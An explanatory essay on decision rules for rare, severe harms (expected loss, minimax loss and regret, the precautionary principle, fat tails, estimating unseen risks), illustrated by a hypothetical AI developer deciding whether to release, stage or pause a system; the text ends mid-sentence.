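# When expected-loss and worst-case decision rules justify precaution against rare, severe harm

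## The choice between a certain cost and a rare disaster

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. A recurring problem is whether to accept a known loss now to avoid a small chance of a very large harm later. Householders face this problem when they consider buying fire insurance, and regulators face it when a company wants to sell a new chemical. Insurers can use records of past fires to estimate how often fires occur. When a harm has never happened, nobody can estimate its frequency this way, and people who agree about every observed fact may still disagree about whether the precaution is worthwhile.

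Decision theorists usually describe such a problem in terms of actions, scenarios and losses. An action is something the decision maker can do. A scenario (or "state of the world") is one way the world might turn out, and the decision maker has to act before learning which scenario is true. A loss is a number for how bad it is to have taken a given action in a given scenario. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) illustrates the scheme with a buyer who tests a few units from a lot of manufactured goods and must then accept or reject the whole lot. The scenarios are the possible shares of defective units. The loss from accepting grows as the true share rises above a break-even point, and the loss from rejecting grows as the share falls below that point.

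Losses here include forgone benefits. If a regulator withholds a medicine that would have cured people, the missed cures count as a loss, even though the medicine hurt nobody.

The decision maker supplies the list of scenarios. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that decision theory does not explain how to determine which scenarios are possible. In the standard theory, a scenario is either on the list or off it, and one that is off it has no influence on the choice.

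### Three rules

An action is dominated if another action does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Almost everyone accepts that there is no reason to take a dominated action, so these can be ruled out before choosing a decision rule. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) states that there is no clearly best way to choose among the remaining actions, and decision theorists have proposed several.

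Write $L(a,s)$ for the loss from action $a$ in scenario $s$, and $\pi(s)$ for the probability that the decision maker gives to scenario $s$. The expected-loss rule, also called the Bayesian rule, is to weight each loss by its probability, add up, and take the action with the smallest total:

$$\min_a \sum_s \pi(s)\,L(a,s)$$

Calculating expected loss requires a probability for every scenario and a scale of losses on which a rise from 0 to 20 is twice as bad as a rise from 0 to 10.

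Minimax loss does without the probabilities. The decision maker looks up the worst loss that each action could bring and takes the action whose worst loss is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_s L(a,s)$$

The rule comes from Wald, who thought it generally reasonable when no probability distribution over the scenarios exists or the decision maker does not know it. Authors who count welfare instead of loss call the same rule "maximin", and *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes it as intentionally ultra-conservative. To apply the rule, the decision maker only needs to rank the losses from best to worst.

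The third rule, minimax regret, goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the loss of an action minus the loss of the best action in the same scenario, so it leaves out whatever part of the damage no choice could have prevented. The decision maker takes the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_s \big[\,L(a,s) - \min_b L(b,s)\,\big]$$

The terms used in the original works can mislead readers. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) used "loss" to mean regret, because he found the word "regret" too charged with emotion. He also gave Wald much of the credit for the idea. In the problems that Wald regarded as typical, every scenario has some action with zero loss, so loss and regret are equal. They differ when even the best action available in a scenario has a loss above zero.

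### A developer who can release, stage or pause

Suppose an AI developer has finished a new system and must make a deployment decision, which means deciding whether, how and under what conditions people can use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the difficulty of this decision to uncertainty about downstream effects and the variety of ways to release a system. The example here simplifies the decision to three actions and two scenarios. The system is either safe or, with probability $p$, has a hidden severe defect. The numbers are invented to show how the decision rules behave and are not estimates for any real system.

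The developer can release to everyone at once. That costs 0 if the system is safe and 10,000 if it is defective.

The developer can pause, which means halting the release for a limited time. The pause costs 10 in delay and forgone benefits, and the example assumes that it removes the danger completely. (Some developers have promised something of the kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy of pausing both development and deployment if the company finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The reviewers thought the commitment clear, but wanted it tied to thresholds that would make the decision to pause unambiguous.)

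Alternatively, the developer can stage the release, admitting users in increasingly large groups and deciding after each one whether to continue. Staging costs 3 and has a 90% chance of catching the defect before it does any damage.

| Action | Loss if safe | Loss if defective | Worst loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000p |
| Stage | 3 | 1,003 | 1,003 | 3 + 1,000p |
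| Pause | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The 1,003 is the average loss from a staged release of a defective system. The loss is 3 if the developer catches the defect and 10,003 otherwise, so a one-in-ten chance of missing it gives an average of one tenth of 10,000 plus the fixed 3. Wald likewise defined the risk in each scenario as the expected loss from the final decision plus the expected cost of the observations that led up to it. One could object that a worst-case rule should not average over outcomes at all. Splitting the defective scenario into "caught" and "missed" would meet the objection, and it would raise the worst loss of staging to 10,003, slightly above that of an outright release. The pause would still have the smallest worst loss by far.

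None of the three actions is dominated, so the choice depends on the decision rule. Release is best if the system is safe, the pause is best if it is defective, and staging is second best in either case.

Each entry's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss in its column, which is 0 if the system is safe and 10 if it is defective.

| Action | Regret if safe | Regret if defective | Largest regret |
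|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Stage | 3 | 993 | 993 |
| Pause | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A developer who follows either worst-case rule therefore pauses. The probability $p$ appears nowhere in the columns that decide the matter, so it makes no difference whether the chance of a defect is one in ten or one in a billion, provided that the developer keeps the defective scenario on the list. (Strictly, both Wald and Savage also let the decision maker choose by lottery. Staging with probability 1% and pausing otherwise brings the largest regret down from 10 to 9.93. That is a very small gain, and the three plain actions are enough for what follows.)

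Under the expected-loss rule, the best choice depends on $p$. Release and staging have equal expected losses when $10{,}000p = 3 + 1{,}000p$, which gives $p = 3/9{,}000$, or 1 in 3,000. Staging and the pause have equal expected losses when $3 + 1{,}000p = 10$, which gives $p = 0.7\%$. The developer should therefore release if $p$ is below 1 in 3,000, stage if it is between 1 in 3,000 and 0.7%, and pause if it is above 0.7%. The lower figure is an action threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution has a lower expected loss than going ahead.

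When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, release has an expected loss of 1, staging 3.1 and the pause 10. At 1 in 100, the expected losses are 100, 13 and 10. At 1 in 1,000, release and the pause tie at 10, while staging has an expected loss of only 4. A developer who compared only release and the pause would therefore miss the option with the lowest expected loss.

All three rules agree when the chance of a defect is above 0.7%, and they disagree below that. Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice is also the expected-loss choice for some set of probabilities, called the least favourable ones. In the developer's case, these are any $p$ of 0.7% or more. A developer who pauses because of minimax loss therefore acts like one who minimises expected loss and believes that the defect has at least a 0.7% chance. If the developer in fact thinks the chance is about 1 in 10,000, pausing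 means accepting a certain loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 1. Whether that is a mistake depends on how far anyone should trust the figure of 1 in 10,000, and most of the argument over worst-case rules is about that kind of trust.

The two worst-case rules agree about the developer but can disagree in other cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and the authorities can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. One group of scientists thinks the lake will die unless it is treated, a second thinks it will recover either way, and a third thinks it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the harm that the treatment does to animals drinking the water counts as 5. Treatment then has losses of 5, 5 and 17 in the three scenarios, and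 doing nothing has losses of 12, 0 and 12. Minimax loss favours doing nothing, since its largest loss is 12 rather than 17. The regrets are 0, 5 and 5 for treatment and 7, 0 and 0 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treatment. The rules differ because, in the third scenario, minimax loss counts the full 17 against treatment, whereas minimax regret counts only 5, since the lake would have died without treatment too.

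### The precautionary principle

In public debate about rare, severe harm, people invoke the precautionary principle more often than any of these rules. The name covers a family of principles that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved the harm. The best-known wording comes from the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, where governments agreed that, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective steps to prevent it. Some versions are decision rules. Hansson reads the principle as minimax loss, others read it as minimax regret, and the philosopher Martin Peterson once formulated it as a rule against any action that has any chance of an outcome below a fixed floor. (If the floor were a loss of 5,000, the developer's only permitted choice would be the pause.) Other versions set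 how strong the signs of danger must be before a regulator acts, and accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed dangers. Still others assign the burden of proof. Under the version that a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up at the Wingspread conference centre in 1998, the developer would have to show that the system is safe, rather than the public having to show that it is dangerous.

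The versions also differ greatly in strength. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, takes the Rio wording as the weak form and argues that in substance it requires regulators to count the losses from both possible mistakes, blocking something harmless and allowing something harmful. Read this way, it is compatible with the expected-loss rule. Kaivanto also quotes a "super-strong" form, which forbids an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this requires the developer to reduce $p$ to zero, which no test that misses one defect in ten can do.

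### Waiting for harm is also a choice

Doing nothing special until some harm has appeared is also a choice, even if it can look like a way to avoid making one. In the loss table, a developer who releases the system to everyone and plans to act at the first sign of damage has chosen the top row. If the defect is severe enough, the first sign of damage is the loss of 10,000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a regulator has to treat a substance in one way or another while the evidence comes in. With asbestos, regulators often disregarded the chance that it caused lung disease because there was no scientific proof, and by the time researchers had established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

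Ordinary statistical practice makes this easy to miss. In a conventional clinical trial, researchers start from the hypothesis that a new treatment and the old one do equally well, and doctors keep to the old one unless the data reject that hypothesis. The convention sets the chance of a false alarm (finding a difference where there is none) at 5% and tolerates a 10 to 20% chance of missing a real difference. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) repeats Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov's 2016 objections that the theory of testing gives no reason for those percentages and ignores how much loss each kind of error causes. Suppose the developer ran a safety test to the same standard, assuming the system is safe and pausing only if the test rejected that hypothesis. If the system were safe, a 5% rate of false alarms would produce an average loss of 0.5, since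 each needless pause is a loss of 10. If it were defective, a 20% rate of misses would produce an average loss of 2,000.

Pausing also costs 10 in the scenario that is probably the true one. Waiting can be a middle course if it includes monitoring. In Kaivanto's model, a policy of "wait and monitor" is best only for a middle range of ratios between the expected cost of wrongly blocking an innovation and the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. His example is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. Staging serves the same purpose for the developer, and it too is best only for a middle range of probabilities, from 1 in 3,000 to 0.7%. It is best in that range because nine times in ten the developer learns of the defect while the damage is still avoidable.

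## Which remote disasters to count

A developer who follows minimax loss pauses because the list of scenarios includes a hidden defect. If the defect is removed from the list, the worst losses are 0 for release, 3 for staging and 10 for the pause, so the developer releases to everyone. Whoever draws up the list therefore largely determines the decision under a worst-case rule. The expected-loss rule is less sensitive to the list, because an extra scenario with a probability of one in a billion barely changes the expected losses unless the loss in it is enormous.

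### What counts as possible

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, asked whether minimax loss could serve as a formal version of the precautionary principle. One of his conclusions was that the answers depend on the standard of possibility. Someone has to exclude the far-fetched scenarios, and it is hard to find a principled place to draw the line. (With enough imagination, almost any action can end in disaster.)

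Supporters of strong precaution do exclude some remote disasters. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), a lawyer's critique, grants that they require a minimum of scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks it enough that someone, somewhere, takes a risk seriously. Carter (2015) describes the usual condition as a credible threat of serious damage, even if scientists are far from establishing the link. The meaning of "credible" then matters a great deal, because under minimax loss a scenario counts in full if it is just credible enough and not at all if it is slightly less so. Dominitz and Manski recall that Manski once looked the word up in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found a circular definition, with "credible" defined as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

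Hansson adds that this kind of precaution is possible only when people can say which outcome is worst. In one of Sunstein's cases, US Navy exercises may harm whales and other marine mammals, but suspending the exercises may leave the country less ready for war. A decision maker who can't say which of these would be worse can't apply minimax loss.

### Precautions carry risks too

Hansson also found that precaution has to apply equally to the dangers of holding back and of going ahead. Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle is based on this point. He considers a strong form of the principle, under which regulators must act against any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Since every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk, the principle forbids them all. Sunstein therefore thinks that it gives no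 guidance, rather than bad guidance.

His examples are ordinary policy questions. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A regulator who requires long trials for new medicines protects some patients from harmful drugs but keeps useful drugs from others.

Sunstein argues that many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they see only some of the risks. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so the harm from a new drug stands out more than the cures forgone. They tend to assume that nature is benign, they notice the hazards that come easily to mind, and they think about how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. They also overlook the indirect effects of regulation. Sunstein proposes that regulators use a "wide viewscreen" and look at the risks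 on all sides.

That remedy also answers the objection, at least for anyone willing to use probabilities, because listing the dangers on both sides is paralysing only if the mere possibility of harm is enough to rule an action out. Suppose the developer adds a scenario in which the system is safe, but an emergency it would have averted strikes during the pause and causes a loss of 10,000. If the chance of this is one in a million, the expected loss of the pause rises from 10 to 10.01, and the ranking of the three actions stays the same for almost any probability of a defect. Under minimax loss, though, the pause would no longer have the smallest worst loss, however unlikely the emergency.

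Sunstein accepts the weak versions, such as the Rio wording, which he thinks sensible and even obvious. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues defend the principle against charges including that it is absolutist and ill-defined. They argue that it is in principle no vaguer than other decision principles, and that people can make it precise through elaboration and practice. They may well be right, but much of that elaboration would consist of specifying which dangers count and how to compare them.

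### Small risks that add up

Hansson also concludes that a decision maker who divides a problem into separate choices, and is cautious in each, may still be reckless overall.

One way for this to happen is through repetition. Suppose each of $n$ independent exposures has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster. The chance of getting through all of them unharmed is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one disaster is

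$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster is 1% after 100 exposures, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. A developer who considers each release separately and ignores any danger with a chance below 1 in 1,000 would ignore the defect every time, even though the chance of disaster over 1,000 releases is nearly one in ten. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* gives the example of a regulator who approves chemicals one at a time, each with a negligible risk, although their combined risk may not be negligible.

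The formula assumes the exposures are independent. If all 1,000 systems share a design and either all have the flaw or none do, the chance of disaster stays at 1 in 10,000 for the whole series, though the damage could be far greater.

The accumulation of risk over repeated releases is also not an objection to the expected-loss rule itself. If each release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand releases have a total expected loss of 1,000, while a thousand pauses lose 10,000. Releasing every time is still the better policy if the developer can absorb the loss from a disaster and continue.

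A disaster that ends the series is different. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare it to the ruin of a gambler who has lost everything and can't keep playing. They argue that people who take a small "one-off" risk of ruin will take more, because each will seem reasonable for the same reasons as the first. With repetition, the chance of ruin approaches certainty, so they conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if that ruin were inevitable.

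This is a good argument against a habit of taking such risks. It is weaker against a single act, because the chance of disaster approaches certainty only if the exposures continue indefinitely and the risk from each doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves each time, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. A developer may be in that position if it learns from each release, but not if it builds a more dangerous system each time.

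### Dangers nobody can name

Some of the worst disasters were ones nobody had considered beforehand, and it isn't obvious what a decision maker can do about such possibilities. Stefánsson argues that it makes little sense to ask how people should respond to a possibility they are missing if they have no idea that they are missing anything. The question does make sense when they suspect a gap, but he finds no consensus on the answer.

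Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, offers a partial answer. Every formal model of a decision leaves things out. Quiggin thinks the omissions are mostly bad, because uncertain quantities more often have a long tail of unfavourable values than of favourable ones, and because things that go wrong tend to make each other worse. The omissions therefore don't cancel out, and estimates are too optimistic on the whole, especially for poorly understood problems. A decision maker who picks the option with the best estimate will be biased towards options that are poorly understood.

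His main illustration is the Rasmussen report of 1974, in which a team working for the US government tried to map every path to a nuclear accident. The team put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The team had considered that general type of accident, but not the actual chain of faults, which the operators' errors made worse. The economist William Nordhaus then estimated the risk from the overall accident record instead of from a map of possible failures. He put the rate of accidents that kill at least one person at about 2,000 per million reactor-years, compared with 32 in the report.

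Quiggin thinks this argument supports placing some burden of proof on whoever proposes an innovation, much as an engineer calculates the best design and then adds a safety margin. It doesn't support demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt or using minimax loss, which he thinks would make sense in environmental matters only if nature were a malevolent opponent. The argument also assumes that people understand the innovation less well than the alternative, but nuclear power and coal both have harmful consequences that people understand poorly. In climate policy, the innovation could be either the limit on emissions, which is a change for companies that burn fossil fuels, or the doubling of carbon dioxide, which is a change to the climate.

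The weakest step is the claim that surprises are mostly bad. Besides the reactor study, Quiggin can cite a long record of investment projects that returned less than their planners predicted. That record is decent evidence about investment projects, but his own list of possible surprises in climate change includes cheap new ways of cutting emissions. People have to judge case by case whether the pattern holds for a new kind of technology.

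Dominitz and Manski try to build the missing scenario into the decision rule. They give each scenario a degree of membership, $\mu(s)$, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully on the list). Degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1 as probabilities do, so a decision maker can raise one without lowering the others. They also add a residual scenario, $r$, meaning "none of the above". One of their examples shows why it might be needed. Two economists modelled the US central bank as weighing three theories of inflation from 1960 onwards. They gave a prior probability (a probability before seeing the evidence) of 1% to each of the two theories that nobody had yet developed. Dominitz and Manski think both belonged in the residual.

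The decision rules then use membership as a weight. The decision maker can multiply each loss by its scenario's membership and choose the action with the smallest total, or multiply each regret by that membership and choose the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Dominitz and Manski set aside a weighted version of maximin. If outcomes are positive amounts of welfare, a scenario with zero membership gives every action a weighted welfare of zero, so the impossible scenario becomes the worst one. Counting outcomes as losses avoids this, but a rule is hard to trust if its answer depends on whether outcomes are counted as welfare or as losses.

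Nobody knows the losses in the residual scenario, so Dominitz and Manski put bounds on the difference between two options. Take release and the pause alone, with a membership of 1 for "safe" and 1 in 10,000 for "defective". On the named scenarios, release has a weighted loss of 1 and the pause 10, a gap of 9 in favour of release. Suppose that in the unnamed scenario release would be worse than the pause by at least 1,000 and at most 10,000. Under the weighted sum, the pause is better if even the smaller figure, multiplied by $\mu(r)$, exceeds the gap:

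$$\mu(r)\times 1{,}000 \;\ge\; 9$$

This holds when $\mu(r)$ is at least 0.009. Release remains better when $\mu(r)$ is 0.0009 or less, and between those values the rule does not determine which is better. Weighted minimax regret uses the larger figure. It favours the pause when $\mu(r)\times 10{,}000$ exceeds 10, the largest regret of the pause in the named scenarios, which requires a membership above 0.001.

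In general terms, the well-understood option is the better choice when the harm it would spare people in the unnamed scenario, weighted by how seriously they take that scenario, outweighs what they lose by it in the scenarios they can describe. That seems a sensible way to put the question, but the inputs are hard to supply, since the developer needs a weight for a scenario no one can describe and a bound on how bad it could be. Dominitz and Manski admit that the weight may be hard to set, and they plan to find out whether real decision makers can use the idea. The condition also assumes that the pause does better in the unnamed scenario. If the pause has unknown consequences too, the lower bound may be negative, and the weighted sum may never favour it.

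### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The expected-loss rule works well for remote scenarios as long as the losses are moderate, but it causes problems when the losses grow as fast as their probabilities shrink.

Suppose the developer begins with the familiar defect, a loss of 10,000 with a chance of 1 in 10,000, which adds 1 to the expected loss of release. Each further defect that is ten times as bad as the last and ten times less likely adds another 1. If staging catches nine in ten of these as well, it becomes a better choice than release after three additions, and the pause becomes a better choice than staging after about seventy. The choice then depends only on where the developer stops listing defects. If each new defect were only five times as bad as the last but still ten times less likely, the additions would be 0.5, 0.25 and so on, the total would never reach 2, and release would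 stay the best choice.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change could be a problem of the first kind. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presents what he called the dismal theorem. It combines two ingredients. One is a standard formula for how badly people are off when their consumption falls to a level $c$:

$$U(c)=\frac{c^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

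When $\alpha$, a measure of risk aversion, is greater than 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The argument also depends on a fat tail, meaning that the probability of outcomes shrinks only slowly as they become more extreme.

Weitzman expected a fat tail because people learn about the world from limited data. If they knew exactly how variable the climate's response was, extreme outcomes might be very rare. But they have to estimate the variability, so they must allow for the chance that it is larger than it looks, and that chance accounts for most of the probability far out in the tail. More data about ordinary conditions help only a little, because they provide little information about conditions nobody has observed. Weitzman drew on 22 studies of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause and allowed for extra greenhouse gases from thawing soils.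 He roughly estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called these numbers "wildly uncertain".

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version of the theorem that shows how it works. Suppose that near zero the probability density of consumption is proportional to $c^k$, so that a smaller $k$ means a fatter tail. The expected utility is then finite only if

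$$k+2-\alpha>0$$

With $\alpha=2.5$ and $k=1.5$, each halving of consumption makes the loss about 2.8 times as large and the probability about 5.7 times smaller. Each halving therefore adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. With $\alpha=3.5$ and $k=1$, each halving makes the loss 5.7 times as large but the probability only 4 times smaller, so each adds more than the one before and the total is infinite.

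Nordhaus objects that a fat tail is not enough by itself, because the tail must be very fat, or risk aversion very high, and the loss must be unlimited. He examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not appear fat enough. He also objects that the formula has a consequence few people would accept. If an asteroid might wipe out all consumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect it even if the probability were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

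He also points out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. An infinite expected loss doesn't help anyone choose between actions unless one action can be shown to reduce it more than another. If no available policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes are irrelevant to the choice of policy. The same applies to decision rules based on regret, because a loss that is equal under every policy adds no regret to any of them.

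His paper suggests a practical test of whether a list of disasters is long enough. Planners writing a building code might begin with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years and find that houses should stand 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance settles, the list is long enough. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the result depends on the rarest earthquakes included, and there is no best distance.

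Weitzman avoided the infinity by putting a finite, "presumably very big" value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing a death. He therefore did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus accepts that tail events are sometimes extremely important, so the remaining disagreement is about how much weight the tail deserves.

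Pascal's mugging, named by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a starker version of the problem. A stranger demands a small sum and threatens to cause astronomical harm by magical means if the victim refuses. Suppose the sum is 10 and the threatened loss is a quadrillion. If the victim gives the story a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000, so under an expected-loss rule the victim should pay. Greater scepticism doesn't solve the problem, because the stranger can always threaten a larger loss. The victim is safe only if the story's probability falls at least as fast as the threatened loss grows, which is much the same condition that determines whether the dismal theorem holds.

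Taleb and his colleagues accept the infinity and base their argument on it. They measure harm by its severity and duration, so harm that lasts forever is infinite. Any probability above zero of such harm gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They avoid the paralysis Sunstein describes by limiting the principle to ruin that could spread through a whole system. Crossing the road is exempt because a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. By the same test, they leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and call for severe limits on genetically modified crops.

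Infinite losses can appear on both sides of a decision. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, compares this problem to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. The wager holds that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes belief in God worthwhile, and the objection is that some other god might punish that very belief. Similarly, high emissions might destroy civilisation, but deep cuts might conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. If both outcomes are infinitely bad and have some probability, both policies have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot rank them. Taleb and his colleagues avoid this problem only by treating some risks as having practically zero probability, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That may be reasonable, but they too must judge which probabilities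 are small enough to ignore.

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) make the opposite complaint, that expected value is insensitive to catastrophe. They compared the risk of global warming with the risk of an asteroid strike that kills everyone, and found that going by expected values would seem to mean doing nothing to avoid extinction. They propose a rule that treats rare and frequent events equally. In practice, this means maximising expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome.

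The two complaints are compatible because they concern different losses. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger object that a small enough probability makes a bounded loss negligible, while Nordhaus objects that when losses are unbounded, the remotest scenario can outweigh everything else. Restricting the worst outcome also brings back the problem of the list because, like minimax loss, it ignores how unlikely the defect is. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved impossibility results for two plausible versions of the precautionary principle as a decision rule, showing how difficult it is to reconcile such a rule with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

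### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to put a limit on losses. Stefánsson reports why the philosopher John Broome doubts that a catastrophe could be unlimited: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet". With a limit, the expected loss stays finite under both the dismal theorem and the mugger's threat.

The drawback is that the answer now depends on the limit, and nobody can observe what the limit should be. If the worst possible loss is 10,000, a pause that loses 10 is better than release when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000. If the limit is 10 million, the chance only has to be above 1 in a million, and if it is 10 billion, above 1 in a billion. Another drawback of a low limit is that all harm beyond it counts as equal. A decision maker who sets the limit at the destruction of one country has no reason to prefer a policy that risks one country to a policy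 that risks two.

A second option is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Regulators often do this, and it saves time. It also lets the victim refuse the mugger, provided that the probability the victim gives the threat is below the cutoff. But the same policy led the regulator to approve the chemicals one by one, and the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the danger. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, a danger with a chance of 1 in 1,000 counts. If an analyst divides it into twenty variants with a chance of 1 in 20,000 each, none of them counts. Applying the cutoff to the total chance of disaster over a whole programme of decisions would address this, but someone would have to decide what belongs to the programme. That is hard when people who haven't been hired yet may decide on the developer's next thousand releases.

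Rendall suggests a third way, which is to give apocalyptic risks special treatment only when there is a known mechanism of harm. Climate change qualifies, since there is good theory and evidence that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. The idea that television broadcasts might attract hostile aliens does not qualify, although Rendall hesitates to dismiss it completely. A harm with a known mechanism can still be very unlikely. The physicist Arthur Compton took seriously the possibility that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and Rendall thinks he was right to, even if the chance was only about three in a million. A probability cutoff of 1 in 100,000 would have excluded that scenario.

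Of the three remedies, this seems to me the wrong one to use alone.

Counting only disasters with a describable mechanism excludes the possibilities nobody can name, which Quiggin expects to be mostly bad. This rule would also have failed at Three Mile Island, where engineers knew the general type of accident but had not foreseen the actual chain of faults. A determined critic can also describe a mechanism for almost anything, such as a route from emissions cuts to nuclear war, so someone still has to judge the evidence for each step.

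A mechanism test is a better way to decide which scenarios to list separately. The developer can list a hidden defect if engineers can explain how it would escape testing and cause damage. The same test applies to the harms of a pause. Everything else goes into a single residual scenario, which gets more weight for a system that works in unfamiliar ways than for a minor update to an old one. The developer still has to choose that weight, because records of past accidents can't determine it.

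## Estimating the chance of a harm that has never happened

Under the expected-loss rule, the developer releases the system if the chance of a severe defect is below 1 in 3,000, pauses if it is above 0.7%, and stages the release if it is in between. Applying the rule therefore requires an estimate of that chance. The most obvious evidence is a record of many trials without harm, though this is usually much weaker evidence than people expect.

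### What a clean record shows

Suppose each use of the system has the same unknown chance $q$ of setting off the disaster, independently of the other uses. The chance of $n$ harmless uses in a row is then $(1-q)^n$. A long clean record would be surprising if $q$ were large, so statisticians rule out every value of $q$ that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

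$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-q)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so

$$q\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a harm has not occurred in n uses, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 3/n on its probability per use. After 1,000 harmless uses, the bound is 0.3%. The approximation is less accurate for short records. After ten harmless uses, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. A 99% bound uses 4.6 instead of 3.

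The bound is an upper limit on $q$, not an estimate of it. A perfectly safe system will always get through 1,000 trials without harm, but a system that fails on average once in 2,000 uses will also do so about 61% of the time. The bound also covers only the kind of use the developer tried. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will meet in operation. If the developer's own staff supplied the 1,000 harmless uses, the 0.3% bound applies only to people who use the system as the staff do.

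### Estimates that start from a prior

To get a probability instead of a bound, the developer starts with a prior for $q$ and updates it on the clean record. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of harm on the next use is then the average of $q$, with each value weighted by how well it predicts the record:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q\,(1-q)^n\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\,dq}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

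Many statisticians prefer a prior proposed by Harold Jeffreys, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and so puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. With this prior, the same calculation gives an estimate of $0.5/(n+1)$. After 1,000 harmless uses, the estimate is about 1 in 1,000 from the uniform prior and 1 in 2,000 from Jeffreys', while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 333. A record ten times as long makes each of these figures about ten times smaller.

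Now suppose the next use does cause harm. The estimate from the uniform prior rises from $1/(n+2)$ to $2/(n+3)$, which is nearly double. The estimate from Jeffreys' prior rises from $0.5/(n+1)$ to $1.5/(n+2)$, nearly triple. Both priors belong to the beta family, in which a number $a$ acts like a count of bad events that the person has already seen. One more event multiplies the estimate by roughly

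$$\frac{a+1}{a}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for the uniform prior and 0.5 for Jeffreys'. An insurer who has seen 5,000 house fires has an $a$ of about 5,000 and would hardly change the estimate after one more fire. Someone with an $a$ of 0.1 should multiply the estimate by 11 after one event.

It can therefore be rational to become much more worried after a first accident. If the developer's estimate for a whole release went from 1 in 5,000 to 3 in 5,000, switching from release to staging would be the right response. SAFE's *Rational Learning About Rare-Disaster Frequencies* (2011), a policy letter from a research institute in Frankfurt, explains the gloom after the 2008 collapse of Lehman Brothers in the same way. Investors knew little about what causes such crashes, so they learned a lot from one, and it was rational for them to expect more crashes and pay less for shares. By the same arithmetic,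 a second accident should raise the estimate by less, only about half under the uniform prior and two thirds under Jeffreys'.

### Nine billion harmless uses

Suppose the developer plans for a million uses and wants to keep the total chance of disaster below 1 in 3,000, the point at which staging becomes better than release. The chance per use must then be below

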